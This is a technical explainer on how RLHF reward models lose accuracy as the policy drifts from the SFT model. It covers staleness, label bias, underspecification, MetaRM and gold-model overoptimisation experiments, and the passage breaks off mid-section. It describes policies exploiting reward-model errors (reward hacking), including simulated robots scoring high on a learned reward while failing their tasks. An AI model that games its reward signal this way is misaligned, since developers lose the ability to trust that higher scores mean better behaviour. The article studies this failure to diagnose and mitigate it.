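# How reward models lose accuracy during RLHF as the policy changes, and how technical content can be lost

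## How RLHF works and where the reward model gets its data

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains a language model on people's choices between answers. Raters see two or more answers to the same prompt and mark the one they prefer. Engineers train a second model, the reward model, to give answers scores that predict those choices, then use the scores to train the language model. The method suits goals such as helpfulness, which nobody can write down as a formula. *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling* (Leike, Krueger and colleagues, 2018) sets out the reasoning behind this approach, which separates learning what to achieve from learning how to achieve it and assumes that, for many tasks, people can judge an outcome more easily than they can produce the right behaviour.

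The standard recipe comes from *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu et al., 2022), which describes how OpenAI trained InstructGPT, a version of GPT-3. RLHF has since become one stage of a longer process. According to the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2026), it dominates the stage concerned with style and hard-to-quantify preferences, while a newer kind of reinforcement learning handles tasks where a program can check the result. *Calibrated Decision Rewards* (Agnihotri and Kapoor, 2026) reports that the kind of reward model described below remains the default, but that DeepSeek-V4 has replaced it with a model that writes out its assessment against a rubric.

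### One prompt, two answers and a label

Suppose a model is asked "Why does salt melt ice?" It has already gone through supervised fine-tuning (SFT), which means training on example answers. InstructGPT used about 13,000 prompts for this stage. The model writes two answers. Answer A explains that salt lowers the freezing point of water, so the ice melts. Answer B also explains this, but adds that dissolved ions make it harder for water molecules to rejoin the crystal, and that ordinary road salt stops working at around −21 °C. A rater reads both and picks A.

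A preference label records that choice, but not the rater's reason or the strength of the preference. It also doesn't show that A is correct. In *Preference Data*, a chapter of the same book, Lambert points out that the chosen answer is only the better of those shown, and that all of them may be right or all wrong. To collect labels faster, Ouyang and colleagues asked raters to rank between four and nine answers at a time for 33,000 prompts, which gives between 6 and 36 pairs per prompt. Their raters agreed with one another about 73% of the time, so even a perfect model of one rater would often mispredict another rater's choices.

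The reward model starts as a copy of the SFT model, with a new final layer that outputs one number r for a prompt and an answer. To connect scores with choices, engineers use the Bradley-Terry model, a formula for the outcome of paired comparisons:

P(A preferred to B) = sigmoid(r(A) − r(B)), where sigmoid(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

The formula follows from assuming that each answer has a positive strength e^r, where r is its score, and that A's chance of winning is its strength divided by the sum of the two strengths. If seven in ten raters prefer A, the corresponding gap in scores is ln(0.7/0.3), or about 0.85. Only differences between scores affect the probabilities, so adding the same constant to every score changes nothing.

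Training adjusts the reward model to make the labels in the dataset as probable as possible. For each pair it minimises

loss = −ln sigmoid(r(chosen) − r(rejected))

If the reward model scores A 0.85 higher than B, the loss is 0.36 when the label favours A and 1.20 when it favours B. When seven of ten raters choose A, the average loss is 0.61, the lowest for any gap. Equal scores would give 0.69. The fitted gap therefore reflects how often raters choose A, which can differ a good deal from how much better A is.

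The reward model's loss is computed only on answers that somebody compared, so its score for any other answer is an extrapolation. Casper, Davies and colleagues (2023) stress in *Open Problems and Fundamental Limitations of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* that many different reward functions can fit the same feedback, even with unlimited data, and that a reward model can generalise badly from correct labels.

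### Training the policy

The language model, now called the policy, is then trained further. A policy is a probability distribution over possible answers to a prompt, and this one starts as a copy of the SFT model. It samples an answer, the reward model scores it, and a reinforcement learning algorithm (for InstructGPT, proximal policy optimisation, or PPO) makes high-scoring answers more probable. Raters take no part in this stage, and InstructGPT's 31,000 prompts for it had no human labels.

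If the score were the only goal, nothing would keep the policy near the kind of answer that raters had compared. The usual objective therefore subtracts a penalty for moving away from the SFT model:

maximise: average of r(prompt, answer) − β × KL(policy ‖ SFT model)

Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence measures how far one probability distribution has moved from another. If A and B are the only possible answers, the SFT model writes each half the time, and the policy writes A 90% of the time, the divergence is 0.9 × ln(0.9/0.5) + 0.1 × ln(0.1/0.5), or about 0.37 nats, the unit used with natural logarithms. If the policy always wrote A, the divergence would be ln 2, about 0.69. If the SFT model wrote A only 1% of the time, the divergence for that same policy would be ln 100, about 4.6. The penalty is therefore much larger when the policy shifts toward answers the SFT model rarely writes than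 when it shifts among answers the SFT model often writes. Real models have too many possible answers to list, so the training code estimates the divergence from the sampled answers by comparing the probabilities that the two models assign to each token.

The number β sets the strength of the penalty. For any β above zero, the objective has an exact ideal solution:

ideal policy(answer) = SFT model(answer) × exp(r(answer)/β) / Z

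Here Z is the sum of the numerators over all answers to the prompt, which makes the probabilities add up to one. For a given prompt, the objective equals β ln Z minus β times the divergence between the policy and this ideal policy. Since β ln Z does not depend on the policy, and the divergence reaches its minimum of zero when the two policies are the same, the ideal policy maximizes the objective. Casper and colleagues cite an interpretation of this result as Bayesian inference, with the starting model as the prior.

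In the salt example, where the SFT model writes A and B equally often and the score gap is 0.85, setting β to 1 gives a policy that writes A 70% of the time, matching the share of raters who preferred it. With β at 0.2, the odds rise to the fifth power of 7/3, about 69 to 1, and the policy writes A in nearly 99% of cases. The warning about −21 °C almost disappears, even though the reward model fits the raters' labels correctly. Real training takes a limited number of approximate steps and may not reach this ideal policy, but it pushes in that direction.

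### What stays fixed while the policy changes

In the basic version of the pipeline, the labels date from before the first step of reinforcement learning.

| Time | Source of the answers | What changes | What stays fixed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised fine-tuning | Example answers | The language model | The examples |
| Labelling | SFT model | The set of preference labels grows | SFT model |
| Fitting the reward model | The same SFT answers | Reward model | Answers and labels |
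| First step of reinforcement learning | Policy, still identical to the SFT model | Policy | Labels, reward model, reference copy of the SFT model |
| Later steps | Policy, now different from the SFT model | Policy | Labels, reward model, reference copy of the SFT model |

The fourth row is the only one in which the reward model scores answers from the same distribution as the answers it learned from. In *Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Ackermann, Ishida and Sugiyama (2025) base their analysis on the point that the two distributions typically match only for the first update.

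In practice, the process is often less rigid than the one in the table. Ouyang and colleagues note that developers can repeat the labelling and training steps, using new comparisons from the current best policy. In their own work, most comparisons came from supervised models and only some from policies trained with PPO. Data generated by the current policy are called on-policy. Lambert notes that people who work with preference data use the term more loosely, for answers from the same family of models, so a dataset described as on-policy may still predate the current policy by several rounds of training.

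### Measuring the reward model on the answers it has to score

A reward model's quality, for the purpose of training, is the share of answer pairs from the current policy that it ranks as the intended judge would. The intended judge is whoever or whatever sets the standard, such as a careful expert or an answer key. Razin, Wang and colleagues (2025) define accuracy the same way in *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?*, but leave the evaluator to choose the distribution that the pairs come from. They warn that accuracy on a standard benchmark can mislead when the policy's answers differ substantially from the benchmark's.

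Developers more often report accuracy on held-out pairs, a portion of the original comparisons that they kept out of training. That figure stays the same throughout reinforcement learning because the reward model and the test set are both frozen. When Ouyang and colleagues trained reward models on four-fifths of their raters and tested them on the remaining fifth, accuracy fell only from 72.4% to 69.6%. This is reassuring about new raters but does not show how accurate reward models are on new kinds of answer. *D2PO* (Singhal, Lambert and colleagues, 2024), which used small models and mostly artificial tasks, found that fresh labels were crucial for a reward model to judge newly sampled answers accurately.

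*How to Evaluate Reward Models for RLHF* (2024) found that, among the top reward models, higher scores on *RewardBench*, an early benchmark, went with worse results after RLHF. *RewardBench 2* (Malik et al., 2025) reports a high correlation between scores on its newer version of the benchmark and later performance, including after PPO. A good fixed test may well help a developer choose between reward models, but it cannot show how far the chosen model's accuracy declines during a run.

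Measuring a reward model's accuracy during RLHF requires judging the policy's own answers as training proceeds, which takes little work only where an answer key exists. Agnihotri and Kapoor, testing their own company's judge, trained a small model on mathematics problems for 100 steps and compared the judge's estimates with the key on 25,600 of the policy's answers. The gap between the two stayed stable over the run. On problems that the starting model mostly failed, however, the judge put the average chance of a correct answer at 28% when the true rate was 17%. The run was short and their judge is not a Bradley-Terry model fitted to SFT answers, so the result is better evidence that the measurement is feasible than of how an ordinary reward model would perform.

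Measuring accuracy as the share of correctly ranked pairs has two weaknesses. As a policy improves, its answers to a prompt may become closer in quality and so harder to rank, which can lower accuracy somewhat even if the reward model makes no new kind of error. The measure also ignores the size of the score gaps, which matters in the exponential solution. Razin and colleagues proved that a perfectly accurate reward model can still train a policy extremely slowly if it gives nearly equal scores to the answers the policy is likely to write.

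### Three faults behind one chart

Leike and colleagues reproduce a chart from earlier Atari experiments in which researchers froze a trained reward model and used it to train a new agent from scratch. The agent's predicted reward rose while its actual game score collapsed. Language-model developers watch for the same pattern, in which reward rises while quality stays flat or falls, but several faults can cause it.

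A reward model is stale when the answers it was trained on no longer resemble what the policy writes. Suppose the policy starts opening every answer about salt and ice with a one-line takeaway and closing with a restatement, a format the SFT model never used. No label covers that format, and the reward model may score it highly only because it shares some features with the clear answers that raters liked. The sign of staleness is that the reward model's scores still match raters' preferences on pairs of answers from the SFT model, but don't match the preferences of the same raters, under the same instructions, on pairs from the current policy. Collecting new labels on the policy's current answers directly addresses the staleness.

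Overoptimisation means that a training run has gone past the point where a higher score from the reward model still means a better answer. Comparing two checkpoints of the policy can reveal it. If the intended judge prefers the earlier checkpoint's answers but the reward model scores the later checkpoint's answers higher, training has gone too far, and stopping sooner or raising β would have helped. Ackermann and colleagues treat overoptimisation as a result of distribution shift, which makes staleness its usual cause. Staleness need not be the only cause, because a reward model also makes mistakes about the SFT model's own answers, and training favours whichever answers the reward model overrates. Since human verdicts at every checkpoint are expensive, much of the research uses a larger "gold" reward model in place of the raters.

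Label bias is a systematic gap between what raters choose and what is better by the standard that matters. If raters pass over answer B because the temperature limit looks like clutter, a reward model that learns to mark down such limits has learned its labels correctly. Casper and colleagues give a numerical example. One kind of answer is always worth 1 to an evaluator. Another is worth 10 when the evaluator recognises its value, which happens 40% of the time, and seems worth nothing otherwise. The first kind wins 60% of comparisons, although the second is worth four times as much on average. In such cases, the reward model agrees with the raters on both old and new pairs. Fresh labels from the same raters under the same instructions would repeat the bias, and only a different judge, such as a subject expert, would reveal it.

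A single run can suffer from all of these problems at once, and they can't be told apart from the reward curve alone. Casper and colleagues say that overoptimisation is hard to detect during training without labels for the kinds of outputs the policy is exploring. They suggest tracking the KL divergence or the disagreement among several reward models as partial substitutes. The survey *Enhancing Large Language Model Reasoning with Reward Models* (2025) recommends looking for answers with unusually high reward but weak independent support, and testing the policy with something other than the reward model that trained it. To detect label bias, those tests must also come from outside the original group of raters.

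## Why a reward model trained on early answers misjudges later ones

Training fits a reward model's parameters to raters' preferences on the pairs of answers in its dataset. If no setting of the parameters can match those preferences on every possible pair, the model will be wrong about some pairs, and errors on pairs that are rare or absent in the dataset add little or nothing to the training loss. In the basic version of RLHF, the SFT model writes the answers in the dataset. The reward model's errors can therefore be concentrated on answers that the SFT model rarely writes, and the policy writes more of these as it drifts.

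### The best fit depends on whose answers are in the data

Let L_SFT(θ) be the average loss of a reward model with parameters θ on pairs written by the SFT model, and let L_now(θ) be its average loss on pairs written by the current policy. The same raters label both. Call the parameters that minimise the first loss θ_SFT and those that minimise the second θ_now. By definition,

L_now(θ_SFT) ≥ L_now(θ_now)

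The two sides are equal at the first step of reinforcement learning and generally differ after it. A real dataset is also finite, so training finds only an estimate of θ_SFT, written θ̂ below. Its extra loss on the current policy's answers has two parts:

L_now(θ̂) − L_now(θ_now) = [L_now(θ̂) − L_now(θ_SFT)] + [L_now(θ_SFT) − L_now(θ_now)]

The first bracketed term comes from having too few labels, and it shrinks to zero as labels accumulate. The second does not depend on the size of the dataset, so it would remain even if a developer labelled a billion pairs from the SFT model. Ackermann and colleagues state this formally.

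Whether the second bracket is zero depends on what the reward model can represent. The loss on a pair of answers is smallest when the predicted probability of each answer being chosen equals the share of raters who choose it. If some setting of the parameters achieves this for every pair, the model is called well-specified, and that setting minimises the average loss however often each pair occurs. If no setting does, the model is misspecified, and its best fit is a compromise between pairs, weighted by how often each one occurs, which changes as the policy drifts.

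This is a case of covariate shift, in which the inputs to a model change while the relation between inputs and labels stays the same. The raters still judge answers by the same standards, and their labels may be good. According to *When is Importance Weighting Correction Needed for Covariate Shift Adaptation?* (2023), the statistician Hidetoshi Shimodaira showed in 2000 that a misspecified model fitted in the ordinary way comes as close to the truth as it can on the training distribution, but that fit can be far from the best one for the new distribution.

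### A straight line through two points

Suppose the quality of an answer depends only on k, the number of examples it contains, and that true quality is 4k − k². The first example adds 3 to quality, the second adds 1, and each further example lowers it. Raters choose between answers according to the Bradley-Terry formula, with true quality as the score. The SFT model always writes answers with zero or one example, and the reward model is r = ak, where a is the only parameter.

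An answer with one example is 3 points higher in quality than an answer with none, so raters choose it about 95% of the time (sigmoid(3)). With unlimited labels, training sets a to 3, and the reward model matches that rate exactly.

| Examples (k) | True quality | Reward model's score |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 3 | 3 |
| 2 | 4 | 6 |
| 3 | 3 | 9 |
| 4 | 0 | 12 |

This reward model is perfect on the answers it was trained on. Suppose the policy then drifts until it writes three or four examples. Raters would choose three over four 95% of the time, but the reward model predicts that they would choose four 95% of the time. Its average loss on such pairs is about 2.9. Scoring every answer equally would give a loss of 0.69, and predicting the raters' true preferences would give 0.19. The best line for the drifted policy has a slope of −3, so θ_SFT and θ_now have opposite signs.

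To score both old and new answers accurately, the reward model needs a more flexible formula than a straight line, as well as more varied data. If the dataset compared all five kinds of answer equally often, the best slope for a straight line would be zero by symmetry, and the model would give every answer the same score.

### When early labels are enough

Adding a second parameter to the reward model, so that r = ak + bk², lets it represent true quality exactly, with a = 4 and b = −1. But the early answers include only k = 0 and k = 1, so the labels determine only that a + b = 3. The straight line (a = 3, b = 0) still fits them perfectly, as does the true function. The early answers lack coverage, meaning they don't vary enough to distinguish the candidates.

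If the SFT model sometimes writes two examples, the comparison between one and two gives a second equation, a + 3b = 1. Only the true formula satisfies both equations. The reward model then correctly ranks three examples above four, although no label covered either. The central argument fails here because a well-specified model with adequate coverage can judge answers unlike any it has seen.

Ge, Tang and colleagues (2023), in *Maximum Likelihood Estimation is All You Need for Well-Specified Covariate Shift*, prove a general version. Under their conditions, ordinary fitting on the old data does as well on the new distribution as any method could, up to a constant factor. The extra loss shrinks roughly in proportion to

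Tr(I_new × I_old⁻¹) / n

where n is the number of labels and I, the Fisher information, measures how tightly data from a distribution pin down each combination of parameters. In the example, suppose half of the early pairs compare zero examples with one and the other half compare one with two. For a policy that writes three or four, the trace is then about 12. If only 1% of early pairs include an answer with two examples, it rises to about 211, so the same precision takes some 17 times as many labels. If none do, no number of labels is enough.

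How far this reassurance extends to real reward models is debatable. Ge and colleagues argue that large models are expressive enough to be approximately well-specified, and a reward model with billions of parameters is far more flexible than a straight line. But the Bradley-Terry formula gives each answer a single score, and the preferences of raters with different tastes may not fit any set of scores. For example, a majority can favour A over B, B over C and C over A. Ge and colleagues' main theorem also assumes a training loss with one minimum, whereas a large neural network can usually fit the same labels in many ways. They also note that ordinary fitting is provably not the best choice in some settings where the model has no fixed number of parameters. A bigger reward model may therefore avoid the straight line's problem but run into the coverage problem.

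### Equal on old answers, different on new ones

Machine-learning researchers call the coverage problem underspecification. Several models can perform equally well on inputs like the training data but behave differently on other inputs. In the example, every pair of parameters with a + b = 3 has the same accuracy on early answers. The score gap between an answer with four examples and one with three is 3 + 6b, so their ranking depends on b, which the labels do not determine.

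In *Causal Confusion and Reward Misidentification in Preference-Based Reward Learning*, Tien, He and colleagues (2022) demonstrated this danger in simulated robots, before most of the work on language models. They gave each of three tasks a known true reward, used it to label 52,326 pairs of robot movements, and fitted a reward model to the labels. They then trained one robot with the learned reward and another with the true one.

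| Task | Accuracy on held-out pairs | Success rate, learned reward | Success rate, true reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reach a target | 96.6% | 10.0% | 82.7% |
| Feed a person | 97.6% | 60.3% | 99.0% |
| Scratch an itch | 92.8% | 1.3% | 97.0% |

Tien and colleagues scored both robots with the learned reward, and the bad robot scored higher in every task, with 277 against 124 in the feeding task. This ruled out the possibility that the failure occurred only because reinforcement learning had not found the behaviour with the highest reward.

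The feeding task closely resembles the straight-line example. Nearly all the recorded movements brought the spoon toward the mouth from in front, so the signed distance between spoon and mouth predicted success about as well as the absolute distance. The reward model learned the signed distance, and the robot learned to carry the spoon toward and even behind the person's head. In the reaching task, the robot folded its arm and spun. Removing input features unrelated to the true reward, such as joint speeds, dramatically improved the reaching robot's behaviour but only slightly raised accuracy on held-out pairs. In some other experiments, higher validation accuracy went with worse behaviour.

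Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023) measured underspecification in language models in *Helping or Herding?* by training many reward models that differed only by chance. They pretrained five copies of T5, a Google language model, at each of three sizes, using a different random starting point for each copy. They then fine-tuned each copy five times for each of three tasks, which gave 25 reward models per task and size. The 25 models had almost the same accuracy on held-out data. At the largest size, 3 billion parameters, accuracy averaged 71.4% on summaries of Reddit posts and 69.2% on helpful dialogue, with standard deviations of 0.8 and 0.6 percentage points.

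The reward models agreed less in best-of-n sampling, where a language model writes n answers and a reward model picks the one it scores highest. Given 16 answers, two reward models from different pretraining runs picked different winners more than half the time, for both summaries and dialogue and at every model size. Some of those disagreements may be harmless, since several of the 16 answers could be about equally good. But the winners also got significantly lower scores from reward models from other pretraining runs than from the model that picked them, and larger models did not close the gap.

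Eisenstein and colleagues also measured how the disagreement between reward models changed during RLHF. Every 2,000 steps, they sampled five summaries per prompt from the policy and compared how pairs of reward models ranked them. The rank correlation fell during training, especially when the KL penalty was weak. Part of this drop could be because the policy's summaries became more alike, which makes any ranking less stable. But reward models from different pretraining runs also agreed less than those from the same run, and similarity between summaries cannot explain this as easily because both groups ranked the same texts.

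Disagreement of this kind reveals only the errors that reward models don't share. For example, a hundred linear reward models fitted to plentiful early labels would all rank an answer with four examples above one with three. *Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment* (2026) proves that averages of many reward models likewise converge on the policy that suits their shared bias.

### Accuracy on the policy's own answers

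Meta reported that reward-model accuracy fell when it trained its Llama 2 models, and controlled experiments help to explain such losses. In the cleanest one, Razin and colleagues changed only the source of the training answers. They trained five reward models on UltraFeedback, a public set of prompts with answers from various language models. For a chosen share of the prompts, they replaced the existing answers with pairs sampled from their own starting policy, a small model called Pythia-2.8B. The same gold reward model labelled all the data, so the standard of quality did not change.

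| Training prompts with on-policy pairs | Accuracy on the policy's answers | Accuracy on UltraFeedback answers |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 66.0% | 63.0% |
| 75% | 65.6% | 73.2% |
| 50% | 64.0% | 75.8% |
| 25% | 61.6% | 75.4% |
| 0% | 58.7% | 76.2% |

The reward model trained with no on-policy data is the most accurate on the public answers and the least accurate on the answers it would have to score in training, where its 58.7% is not far above chance. Raising the on-policy share to three-quarters recovers nearly all of the lost accuracy and lowers accuracy on the public answers by 3 points. Raising it to 100% gains almost nothing more and lowers accuracy on the public answers by another 10 points. A developer who replaced the old data entirely would therefore create a new weakness on the public answers.

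Even the best figure in the middle column is modest, perhaps because two answers from one small model tend to be close in quality. The experiment also uses the policy as it is before training, so the table compares two fixed sources of answers and does not track a policy as it drifts. But when used in training, reward models with high accuracy on the public answers and low accuracy on the policy's own guided the policy poorly and tended to produce overoptimisation.

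An earlier comparison covers more models and a messier kind of shift. It concerns two types of reward model. The explicit type is the one described so far. The other comes from Direct Preference Optimization (DPO), a method that trains the policy on preference labels without a separate reward model. Rearranging the formula for the ideal policy gives

r(answer) = β × ln(policy(answer) / SFT model(answer)) + a constant for each prompt

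so any policy trained in this way implies a reward model. Lin, Seto and colleagues (2024), in *On the Limited Generalization Capability of the Implicit Reward Model*, trained both types with three language models on three preference datasets, and tested each on held-out pairs from its own dataset and on five other datasets. Averaged over the nine combinations, accuracy fell from 76.6% to 66.3% for explicit reward models and from 76.7% to 63.5% for implied ones.

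Drift in the answers caused only part of the 10- and 13-point losses. The other datasets also had different prompts and, in some cases, different judges. GPT-4 labelled some and people labelled others, and a reward model can lose points just because the new judge has different preferences. Lin and colleagues therefore ran a second test that kept UltraFeedback's prompts and labelling method but used new answers from Llama 3 models, before and after preference training. The explicit reward model again did better than the implied one. It was also more useful for training. After two further rounds of DPO, a small policy beat GPT-4 in 13.9% of length-adjusted comparisons when the explicit model supplied the scores, and in 11.1% when the implied model did.

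An implied reward model can learn to recognise correct answers without learning to write them. In *Why is Your Language Model a Poor Implicit Reward Model?* (Razin, Lin and colleagues, 2025), an implied model was tested on a puzzle that asks for a route through a network visiting every point once and returning to the start. It distinguished correct routes from incorrect ones 99.3% of the time but could not produce a single correct route. This counts against the suggestion that implied models are less accurate because they must learn both skills. The paper instead traces the weakness to their dependence on wording. An explicit reward model computes its score from the network's internal representation of the answer, which paraphrases tend to share. An implied model computes its score from the probabilities of particular tokens, so training that raises the score of one answer may leave the score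 of a paraphrase unchanged or even lower it. In the paper's experiments, explicit models did better on paraphrased and translated answers, while implied models did as well or better when the subject changed to mathematics or code. How much accuracy a reward model loses therefore depends on the kind of drift as well as the amount. A policy that adopts a new format for the same content creates the kind of shift that reduces implied models' accuracy most.

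In *RewardBench 2*, Malik and colleagues examined how the match between reward model and policy affects the trained policy. They ran PPO on one SFT model with 17 different reward models and averaged the results over nine tests of ability. The SFT model began at 54.1, and a version trained with DPO on the same preference data reached 60.3. Reward models that matched the policy brought it to about the DPO level, with benchmark scores ranging from 49.8 to 68.5. Results dropped significantly when the reward model was built from a different line of models than the policy, or when its training prompts differed from those used in PPO. This happened even with some of the reward models that scored highest on the benchmark. The mismatch in model line lowered results the most, and the gap remained under a weaker KL penalty.

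In best-of-16 sampling, by contrast, benchmark scores predicted results well, with a correlation of 0.87 across 113 reward models. Drift plausibly explains the difference. Picking the best of 16 answers moves the output at most ln 16 − 15/16, or about 1.8 nats, from the model that generated them, and every candidate is still an answer that model would give, whereas PPO has no such limit. But Malik and colleagues did not measure accuracy on the policy's answers during PPO, and a shared model line could help for other reasons, so their result is more useful as practical advice than as evidence about staleness.

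### Narrowing scores and MetaRM

*Alleviating Shifted Distribution in Human Preference Alignment through Meta-Learning* (Dou, Liu and colleagues, 2025) appears to show directly how a reward model becomes outdated during training. The researchers sampled two answers from the policy for each of 1,000 training prompts and recorded the difference between the two scores. The differences narrowed as PPO progressed, and after training the reward model gave nearly the same score to both answers for most prompts. The researchers concluded that the reward model was losing its ability to tell answers apart, and they designed a method called MetaRM to restore it.

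The same pattern would appear if the answers had become more alike. RLHF moves probability toward high-scoring answers, so two samples from a trained policy should get closer scores even when the reward model makes no new mistakes. In the salt example, two samples from the starting policy get different scores half the time, but with β at 0.2, two samples from the ideal policy do so in only about 3% of cases. The variance of the score difference falls by a factor of about 18, although the reward model is frozen and its scores for A and B have not changed.

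Dou and colleagues' own figures give this alternative some support. They scored the similarity of each model's answers by combining overlap in wording with closeness in meaning, so a lower score means more variety. The SFT model scored 0.07 on harmless dialogue, 0.04 on helpful dialogue and 0.06 on summaries. After ordinary PPO, the scores were 0.47, 0.29 and 0.36. The answers had lost much of their variety, but the measure covers answers across the whole test set rather than two answers to one prompt, so it doesn't establish that the alternative is correct.

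Narrow scores are also a poor sign of inaccuracy. In the Pythia experiment, Razin and colleagues put all reward models on the same scale and measured the variance of their scores on the policy's answers. The gold reward model, which is perfectly accurate by definition, had a variance of 0.26, lower than that of any of the five models trained on its labels. Separating the two explanations would require raters to judge the same late pairs. If they often had a clear preference where the scores were nearly equal, the reward model would have lost some of its ability to tell answers apart. If they were as undecided as the scores suggest, the narrow scores would correctly reflect how similar the answers were. The narrowing may well have both causes.

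MetaRM aims to widen the scores without collecting new labels. It uses the old preference pairs together with unlabelled answers from the current policy, five to a prompt. For each prompt it measures the spread of the scores as

J = (2/k²) × sum over pairs of sigmoid(|r(answer i) − r(answer j)|)

where k is here the number of answers. Each update of the reward model then has four steps:

1. Compute J on a batch of the policy's new answers.
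2. Move the parameters a small step in the direction that increases J, giving temporary parameters θ′.
3. Compute the ordinary preference loss on a batch of old labelled pairs, using θ′.
4. Apply the gradient of that loss to the original parameters and discard θ′.

To a first approximation, this adds a term to the ordinary loss that favours parameters at which the same changes would both improve the fit to the old labels and spread out the new scores. Old pairs that help to separate the new answers therefore count for more. J uses only the size of the difference between two new answers' scores, so it doesn't indicate which answer should score higher. That information has to come from the old labels, so MetaRM depends on what the reward model learns from them also applying to the new answers.

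Dou and colleagues tested the method on Llama 2 with 7 billion parameters. In each round they adapted the reward model to answers from the previous round's policy (the SFT model in the first round) and then ran PPO. Human judges compared the resulting answers with the SFT model's on 100 prompts per task, without knowing which model had written which answer.

| Round | Harmless dialogue (win / loss) | Helpful dialogue (win / loss) | Summaries (win / loss) |
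|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 48% / 20% | 44% / 17% | 54% / 30% |
| 2 | 63% / 9% | 65% / 8% | 57% / 31% |
| 3 | 72% / 6% | 69% / 2% | 63% / 22% |
| 4 | 68% / 5% | 65% / 12% | 77% / 16% |
| 5 | not reported | not reported | 69% / 19% |

Win rates peaked in round three for dialogue and round four for summaries. With 100 prompts, a win rate near 70% has a standard error of about 4.6 points, so no single decline after a peak is convincing. But win rates declined after a peak in all three tasks, and GPT-4 as a judge put the peaks in the same rounds. One would expect a method that keeps reusing the same labels to reach a ceiling, because those labels contain no information about what raters think of a format that appeared only later.

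In human comparisons with ordinary PPO, MetaRM's best round won 58% and lost 18% on harmless dialogue, won 67% and lost 5% on helpful dialogue, and won 54% and lost 27% on summaries. These results are better evidence for MetaRM than its wider score differences, which it is trained to produce. They don't show which explanation of the narrowing is right, since wider differences can speed up learning whether or not the old scores had become inaccurate. Comparing MetaRM with ordinary PPO repeated for the same number of rounds would show how much of the gain comes from the extra training. On held-out pairs from the original dataset, the adapted reward models were about as accurate as the ordinary one, so this is another case of reward models that perform similarly on old answers but behave differently on new ones.

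### How much error a given amount of drift allows

None of these experiments gives a general rule for how reward-model error grows with drift. Tang, Chen and He (2026), in *Generalisation of RLHF under Reward Shift and Clipped KL Regularisation*, prove an upper limit. They bound the gap between a policy's measured performance and its true performance by a sum of three terms. Two concern the finite sample of prompts and answers and a shortcut in computing the KL penalty. The third, the reward-shift term, is

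C × √(mean squared error of the reward model on its training distribution)

with C = √(1 + χ²(current policy's answers ‖ training answers))

The chi-squared divergence, χ², also measures how far one distribution has moved from another, and C is an amplification factor. The average error on the policy's answers equals the average error on the training answers when each error is weighted by how much more often the policy writes that answer. By the Cauchy-Schwarz inequality, this weighted average is at most C, the root mean square of the weights, times the root mean square of the errors.

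If the policy always writes a kind of answer that made up 1% of the training data, C is 10. A reward model that scores answers between 0 and 1, with a typical error of 0.05 on the training distribution, could then overrate the policy by as much as 10 × 0.05 = 0.5. C is at least e^(KL/2), so it grows quickly with the policy's KL divergence from the training answers. At about 6 nats, the limit for this reward model passes 1, the largest error possible on this scale, and is no longer informative.

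Tang and colleagues show that C is at most the product of one factor for the change in prompts and another for the change in answers. This is consistent with Malik and colleagues' finding that a mismatch in training prompts is harmful on its own. Under the error bound, a labelling budget can go toward more labels of the old kind, which can reduce the error on the training distribution, or toward labels on answers closer to the current policy's, which reduce C. The bound gives no formula for dividing the budget between them. The theory measures error against the true reward, so label bias counts as part of the error on the training distribution.

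The bound is an upper limit, so real errors may be much smaller. When the policy writes answers that never occurred in training, C is infinite and the theorem does not apply. This happens with both the straight-line reward model, which wrongly ranks four examples above three, and the two-parameter model trained on answers with up to two examples, which ranks them correctly. The chi-squared factor depends only on how often the training data contained answers like the policy's. Ge and colleagues' formula can stay finite for the two-parameter model because it also depends on what can be learned about the parameters from the old answers, but it assumes that the reward model can represent the truth.

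## How training pushes the policy toward the reward model's errors

An upper limit on error describes the worst case, in which the policy moves straight to the answers that the reward model overrates. RLHF pushes the policy toward this case because it favors high scores, and an answer can score highly either because it is good or because the reward model overrates it. A policy that drifted at random would rarely reach the worst case, because it would meet underrated answers about as often as overrated ones.

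### Selection makes random errors one-sided

Suppose the SFT model's answers to a prompt are all equally good. The reward model scores 80% of them correctly, 10% one point too high and 10% one point too low, so its average error is zero. We then sample 16 answers and keep the one with the highest score. The chance that at least one of the 16 is overrated is 1 − 0.9^16, or 81%, and in that case we keep an overrated answer. The average error on the kept answers is therefore about +0.81. This procedure, called best-of-n sampling, produces the bias without training the language model any further.

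Reinforcement learning also pushes the policy toward overrated answers, by raising their probability. Under the formula for the ideal policy, their share of the output rises from 10% to 25% when β is 1, and to 95% when β is 0.2.

The distance that best-of-n moves the output has a simple formula, which Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues (2020), in *Learning to summarize from human feedback*, used to compare it with PPO. Rank all possible answers by score, and let u be the fraction that score below a given one. For a single sample, u is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1. For the best of n, its density is n × u^(n−1), because the other n − 1 samples must all score lower. The KL divergence is the average logarithm of that density over the winning answers:

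KL = ln n + (n − 1) × (average of ln u) = ln n − (n − 1)/n

since ln u averages −1/n for the winner. If some answers tie, the divergence is smaller. A thousand samples cost 5.9 nats, and each further doubling of n adds only about 0.7.

Usually the answers differ in quality, and a high score reflects some quality and some error. The simplest case is a score equal to quality plus an independent error, with both normally distributed around zero. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, give the result:

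expected quality = score × Var(quality) / (Var(quality) + Var(error))

If true quality and error have equal variance, half of any high score is error on average. With a variance of 1 for each, the top-scoring of 16 answers gets about 2.5 on average, of which 1.25 is true quality. The top-scoring of 1,000 gets about 4.6, of which 2.3 is true quality. As the number of answers grows, the reward model overrates the top answer by more, but that answer's true quality also rises. Errors of this kind make optimisation less efficient but can't make it harmful.

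### The gold-model experiments

Gao and colleagues studied how true quality changes as optimisation continues. In place of human raters, they used InstructGPT's 6-billion-parameter reward model as a "gold" reward model. They labelled 100,000 pairs of answers by marking the answer with the higher gold score as preferred, and kept a tenth of the pairs as a test set. They then trained smaller reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on the labels and optimised a 1.2-billion-parameter policy against each one. They used both best-of-n and PPO, with no KL penalty in the main PPO runs.

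The gold score rose, peaked and then fell, while the trained reward model's score kept rising. Lambert distinguishes this from overfitting, in which a model does well on its training examples and badly on new ones. Here the policy does get better at earning the reward model's score, but a higher score no longer indicates better responses.

Gao and colleagues found that two short formulas describe the gold score well. With d as the square root of the KL divergence from the starting policy,

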